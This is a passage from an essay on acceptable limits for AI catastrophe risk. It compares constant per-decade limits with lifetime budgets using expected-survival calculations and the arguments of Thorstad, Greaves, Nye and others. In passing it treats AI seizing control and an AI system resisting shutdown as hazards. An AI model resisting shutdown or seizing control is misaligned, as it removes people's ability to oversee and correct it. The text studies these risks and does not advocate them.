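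The other options are attempts to remove the floor. If the floor comes from a particular activity, such as running AI systems powerful enough to seize control, people could end that activity. A floor of 0.01% per decade that lasts for 1,000 years and then disappears adds about 1% to the lifetime risk, so a 10% budget can be met again. Other permanent hazards, such as asteroids, might remain, but they wouldn't count against a budget for AI.

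Ending the activity might be dangerous, especially if an AI system resisted or if much of the economy depended on it. If shutting the systems down carried a one-time risk of 1%, that would equal the risk from about 1,000 years at the floor, so a shutdown would be safer only over longer periods. It would also have to be permanent, even though people would still know how to build such systems.

Finally, people could try to make the loss recoverable by founding independent settlements that can rebuild one another. If each has a 1% chance of destruction per decade, the chance of losing all of them in the same decade is 1 in 10,000 with two settlements and 1 in a million with three. As with backup copies of data, if the number of settlements stayed fixed, the risk per decade would never fall below a fixed minimum.

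The settlements would also have to differ from one another. Eubanks illustrates this with a game in which each member of a population can play or sit out each turn. Playing is safe on every odd-numbered turn until turn 999, which kills every member that plays. The population survives only if some members happened to follow a different rule and sat that turn out. Settlements that all relied on the same AI system could likewise fail together, so two would be no safer than one against a flaw in that system, however far apart they were.

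## What it would mean to accept eventual catastrophe

Someone could grant that a constant limit ends in catastrophe and accept it anyway, because humanity will not last forever. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that extinction is inevitable, if only because of the heat death of the universe. She therefore regards only premature extinction as catastrophic. If she is right, we should judge a limit by how much sooner extinction comes under it, since no rule leaves any chance of surviving forever.

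### Adding the AI hazard to the natural one

The length of the human record suggests that the natural risk of human extinction is at most about 1 in 870,000 a year. If it is exactly that and nothing else threatens humanity, the expected future is 870,000 years. Small independent risks add up, so if n is the annual natural risk and a is a constant annual risk from AI, the expected future is 1/(n + a) years.

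| AI hazard per year | Expected future | Share of the future lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870,000 years | 0 |
| 1 in 100 million | about 862,000 years | 0.9% |
| 1 in a million | about 465,000 years | 46.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 9,900 years | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 (about 1% in any ten years) | about 1,000 years | 99.9% |

If a is the constant annual risk that AI ends humanity and n is the constant annual risk that nature does, AI shortens humanity's expected future by a share of a/(n + a), which is also the probability that AI ends humanity before nature does. The argument that humanity will end anyway is therefore a reasonable defence of Russell's ceiling of 1 in 100 million a year, but a very poor defence of a limit of 1% in any ten years.

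Even the defence of Russell's ceiling depends on the natural hazard, and 1 in 870,000 a year is an upper estimate. If the natural hazard were only 1 in 500 million a year, the rate Russell uses for events such as asteroid impacts, humanity could expect to last 500 million years. Adding an AI hazard at his ceiling would cut that to about 83 million. People might also learn to prevent natural disasters, and a permanent AI hazard would then shorten humanity's expected survival by even more.

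An AI hazard shortens the expected future by less when other human-made hazards are high. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and the rest came to 0.1% a year, an AI hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year would shorten the expected future only from about 1,000 years to about 910. But every hazardous industry could use the same excuse. If ten industries each posed a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, each could truthfully claim that stopping alone would lengthen the expected future by only about 11%. If they all stopped, the expected future would grow from about 1,000 years to 870,000.

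### The value of one safer century

David Thorstad, whose doubts about the time of perils came up earlier, turns expected length into expected value in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Adding up the survival probabilities, as for the mean wait, makes the future worth

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

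At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth as much as four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth as much as 999. A limit of 1% in any ten years allows a risk of up to about 9.6% per century. At that level of risk, the future is worth about nine and a half centuries.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, and the risk then returns to r. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survivors gain this century and everything after it, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The gain is therefore

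fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether that risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth fifty, so each is worth half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century, because the risk returns in the next.

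A permanent cut in risk is worth much more than one that lasts a century. Reducing the risk by a fraction f in every century adds f/(1 − f) × v/r, so halving it forever adds v/r and roughly doubles the value of the future. Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.5% in any ten years would raise that value from about 9.5 centuries to about 19.5 if every later generation kept to the new limit. If the old limit returned after a century, the gain would be only half a century. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to risks that vary and to effects that last for different lengths of time.

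Thorstad finds that even a permanent cut in risk is worth little when the risk is high. Lowering the risk from 20% to 18% in every century is worth only five-ninths as much as one century of human existence. He also doubts that anything people do now could lower the risk millions of years from now.

Later centuries may be better than this one, with more people or better lives. Suppose the nth century is worth n times as much as the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half as much as the present century if the risk per century, r, is 20%, but 50 times as much if r is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of n, it is worth 4.5 times as much at 20% and 49,950 times as much at 0.2%. So the more dangerous someone thinks all future centuries will be, the less they should value making this one safer.

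If the risk equals a limit of 1% every decade, catastrophe is eventually certain. Even so, the expected value of the future is infinite if each decade is at least about 1.01% better than the last. That requires endless exponential growth, which Thorstad considers implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

### Period risk and cumulative risk

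In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticises a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom assumed that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

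Thorstad replies that this works only for the cumulative risk over the billion years. People usually estimate, and can usually influence, the period risk, meaning the risk in one century. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in every century must be at most about 1.8 in a million (his paper gives 1.6). Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times as high. A tiny reduction in cumulative risk could therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk in every century.

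A limit of 1% in any ten years is about 50,000 times too loose for that purpose. Russell's ceiling of about 1 in a million per century is strict enough, but it would leave only about a 0.005% chance of lasting a billion years.

Thorstad also objects when analysts value the reduction of one risk as if there were no others. His example is a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. In the lowest estimate he examines, it costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved. The cost rises to $50 if humanity faces a total risk of 20% per century, and to $250 if the programme works for only one century.

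Two published replies dispute the assumption of constant risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* starts from the Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which implies a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years. Its author finds that figure intuitively much too high and cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. If Stern's rate and a rate of 0.01% a year for Ng are equally credible, the chance of surviving 5,000 years is about 31%, almost all of it from the possibility that Ng is right. The author also gives a 5% to 10% chance, described as a subjective judgement, that some development will secure humanity's long-term survival.

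*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes much the same argument about value that Shulman made about life expectancy. In its example, there is a 10% chance that a state of near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else would destroy humanity before it gets there. Together, these two uncertainties reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of only 100, which hardly matters if the future might contain 10⁵² people.

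In Thorstad's own model, the value of reducing risk this century depends heavily on whether and how soon the risk later falls. If the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20%. Someone who gives the safer future only a 10% chance should still value the cut at about 1.7 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the cut is worth only 0.4 of a century, even if safety is certain to follow. Humanity would then be like a person who faces a 20% chance of dying every day for a year, and who would do better to enjoy the time left than to spend it making tomorrow slightly safer.

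The replies are convincing when nobody has chosen the level of hazard, since the true rate may turn out to be very low. They don't justify a constant limit that developers always use in full, because such a limit keeps the hazard high by design. If near-zero risk is possible, using the full allowance forever would lose nearly all the value these authors hope for.

Another argument in *Contra Thorstad* is more favourable to a constant limit. A civilisation bound to destroy itself after 10,000 years might still create enormous value first, for example by running huge numbers of happy digital minds. This could happen, but only if later people want such a population and digital minds can be happy. One commenter objected that an argument that depends on powerful technology and a small chance of a vast population will persuade far fewer people than the original case for reducing risk.

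### Equal chances for each generation

In The Strategist, Joseph Nye argues against trying to add up the interests of generations over thousands of years, because nobody knows what distant generations will value or how much risk they will accept. He thinks we owe them roughly equal access to important values, including "equal chances of survival", but that this doesn't require eliminating all risk.

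A constant limit fits this principle well because every generation faces the same maximum risk and may take the same amount of risk for its own benefit. Under a lifetime budget, the first few generations can use up most of it.

But equal odds in each generation still leave later generations less likely to exist. If the risk stays at a limit of 1% in any ten years, each 30-year generation faces about a 3% risk. The chance that anyone will be alive is then about 74% in 300 years and 5% in 3,000 years. Later generations would all have the same chance of existing only if the risk fell to zero once the first of them had arrived.

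A defender of the limit can answer that people who never exist are not treated unfairly, and that everyone who does exist faces the same odds. This answer is coherent, but it rests on a disputed view about what we owe to possible people that doesn't follow from equality alone. Equality also doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, since a 50% risk in every generation would be equal too.

Nye seems to want more than equality between generations. He ends with Garwin's schedule for nuclear war, in which the hazard falls by a fifth each year, and writes that we can "live moral lives" with the resulting 5% total. Under that schedule, more than 99% of the risk comes in the first 30 years, so later generations are much safer than the present one. Both Garwin's schedule and a constant hazard would satisfy the principle that no generation should leave its successors a higher hazard than it faced,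 though a constant hazard would only just satisfy it.

### Discounting by the hazard

The chance that humanity won't survive to enjoy a future benefit is a reason to give that benefit less weight now. Many philosophers reject pure time preference, which discounts later lives merely because they come later, but discounting for the chance that those lives never happen is much less controversial. Thorstad suggests that high existential risk could therefore support much of the case against longtermism (the view that the far future should dominate present decisions) that critics have tried to base on pure time preference.

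*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates extinction risk from ordinary mortality. Each year, a person dies with probability m and humanity becomes extinct with probability M. A selfish person gives next year a weight of (1 − m)(1 − M) and does not care which of the two kills them. Someone who values their descendants' consumption as much as their own gives next year a weight of 1 − M if the population is constant, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

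People who come to believe that extinction is more likely should therefore give less weight to the distant future. A benefit a century away keeps 90% of its weight at an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and 37% at 1% a year. Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the danger weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it, unless people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk.

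That exception covers many cases, because the purpose of prevention is to lower the hazard. Their paradox applies best to measures with a temporary effect. Removing a one-time 1% risk of extinction saves about ten expected years if the hazard afterwards is 0.1% a year, but only one year if it is 1%. Halving a permanent hazard of 1% a year adds 100 expected years and also makes people more patient.

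Discounting by the hazard can also become circular. Suppose a government permits an AI hazard of 0.1% a year, discounts the future by that hazard, and concludes that people 5,000 years from now hardly matter because they will probably never exist. The risk it permitted would be part of the reason they never exist. A government should therefore discount only by the hazards that its limit on AI cannot change when it chooses that limit.

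### People now alive

Some moral views count only the interests of people who already exist, or who will exist whatever we decide. Greaves notes that it is unclear how bad extinction is on these person-affecting views, whereas a view that adds up everyone's welfare readily implies that extinction is enormously bad. Views that put a very high priority on preventing suffering may not count extinction as bad at all.

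For people now alive, the expected loss is much smaller. Suppose they have a death rate of 2.5% a year from other causes, which gives them 40 more years on average. A permanent AI hazard of 0.1% a year would shorten their lives by about a year and a half on average. The loss would be about two months at 0.01% a year, 14 hours at 1 in a million, and eight minutes at Russell's ceiling. If AI gave them two extra years of healthy life through better medicine, they could reasonably accept a limit of 1% in any ten years, which is about 0.1% a year.

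These figures are based on a catastrophe that kills everyone quickly, but it could also be a permanent loss of control that people survive. Greaves gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to hold power forever and leaves most people with very poor lives. Someone who thinks extinction is no great loss to the unborn could still object strongly to that. But Greaves thinks that AI replacing humans need not be a catastrophe if the AI is intelligent and sentient, or creates many beings with good lives. Someone who expected such successors might accept more risk than someone who cares about humans in particular.

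### Consent and the benefits required

Nobody can consent to a limit on AI risk the way a patient can accept the risk of their own operation, because the risk falls on everyone, including people who refuse and people in countries that have no say over the developers. Governments impose some risks by majority vote, such as the risks from roads and power stations, but the losing side usually survives and can campaign against the decision.

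Thorstad asks what ethical means could bind later generations to a low level of risk when they had no voice in the agreement. He also doubts that any generation could enforce it, because each would suffer only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe and none could punish its successors for taking too much risk. If the target is an average risk of 1 in a million per century and one careless generation lets the risk reach 1 in 10 for a century, about 100,000 later centuries would need to have no risk to bring the average back to the target.

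Binding successors to a strict limit is different from exposing them to a danger, because they can repeal the limit but can't reverse an extinction or recall an AI system that nobody can switch off. So a society that cares about consent could make the limit expire unless each generation renews it, and allow only systems that the next generation will be able to shut down.

Another approach is to ask what risk people would accept if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. If everyone in this imaginary agreement is sure to exist, each can weigh the risk in their own lifetime against the benefits, and may well accept about as much risk as people alive today would. If the group also includes everyone who would have lived without the AI hazard, most of them would never exist even at a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, so they would presumably refuse.

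Anyone who defends a limit for its benefits should show that the benefits are large enough. If all generations count equally and the only other threats to them are natural, AI must make each remaining year valuable enough to make up for the years lost. At an AI hazard of 1 in 100 million a year, life would need to be about 0.9% better. At 1 in a million it would need to be nearly twice as good, at 1 in 10,000 about 88 times as good, and at 1 in 1,000 about 870 times as good.

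Extra consumption is unlikely to achieve this. In the earlier example with γ at 1.5, unlimited consumption was worth at most one and a half times present consumption, which would justify a permanent hazard of no more than about 1 in 1.7 million a year. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner find that impatience reduces the weight a person gives to both a later extinction and the later benefits of AI.

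A better justification for accepting the risk would be that AI protects people from other dangers. Suppose other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, and AI eliminated them while adding a 0.01% chance of its own. The expected time until catastrophe would rise from about 1,000 years to about 10,000. Anyone defending the limit this way would have to show that AI would eliminate those dangers and that less dangerous systems couldn't provide the same protection.

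### The limit each view could accept

The formula for the share of the future lost also works with discounting if n is replaced by d, the total rate at which later years lose weight for reasons other than AI. The table uses a tolerance of 1% for illustration, so the last column gives the permanent AI hazard that would reduce the future's total value by 1% under each view.

| What counts | d | Loss at an AI hazard of 0.1% a year | Yearly AI hazard that costs 1% |
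|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 2.5% a year | 3.8% | 1 in 4,000 |
| All generations, discounted at 5% a year | 5% a year | 2.0% | 1 in 2,000 |
| All generations, with other hazards of 0.1% a year | 0.1% a year | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |
| All generations, with only the natural hazard | 1 in 870,000 a year | 99.9% | 1 in 86 million |
| All generations, with an expected future of a billion years | 1 in a billion a year | nearly 100% | 1 in 100 billion |

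Growiec and Prettner describe the 5% discount rate as typical of economic models. Only people who hold one of the first two views would come close to accepting a 1% risk of catastrophe in any ten years, and even they would need AI to bring benefits worth 2% to 4% of what they value. Russell's ceiling is just about acceptable to someone who takes the natural hazard as the baseline. On the last view, risk at that ceiling would reduce the expected future by about 91%.

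The table has no row for Nye's principle because the principle limits how the hazard may change over time but doesn't set its level. It also has no row for a view based on consent, because the acceptable level would depend on what each generation agreed to.

Someone who gives great weight to a very long future would care most about whether the hazard ever ends. A single 1% risk that led to lasting safety would reduce the expected length of a billion-year future by 1%, far less than a permanent hazard of 1 in 100 million a year would. That person could accept a gamble that uses a whole decade's allowance under the 1% limit, and still reject Russell's much stricter ceiling if developers meant to take that much risk forever.
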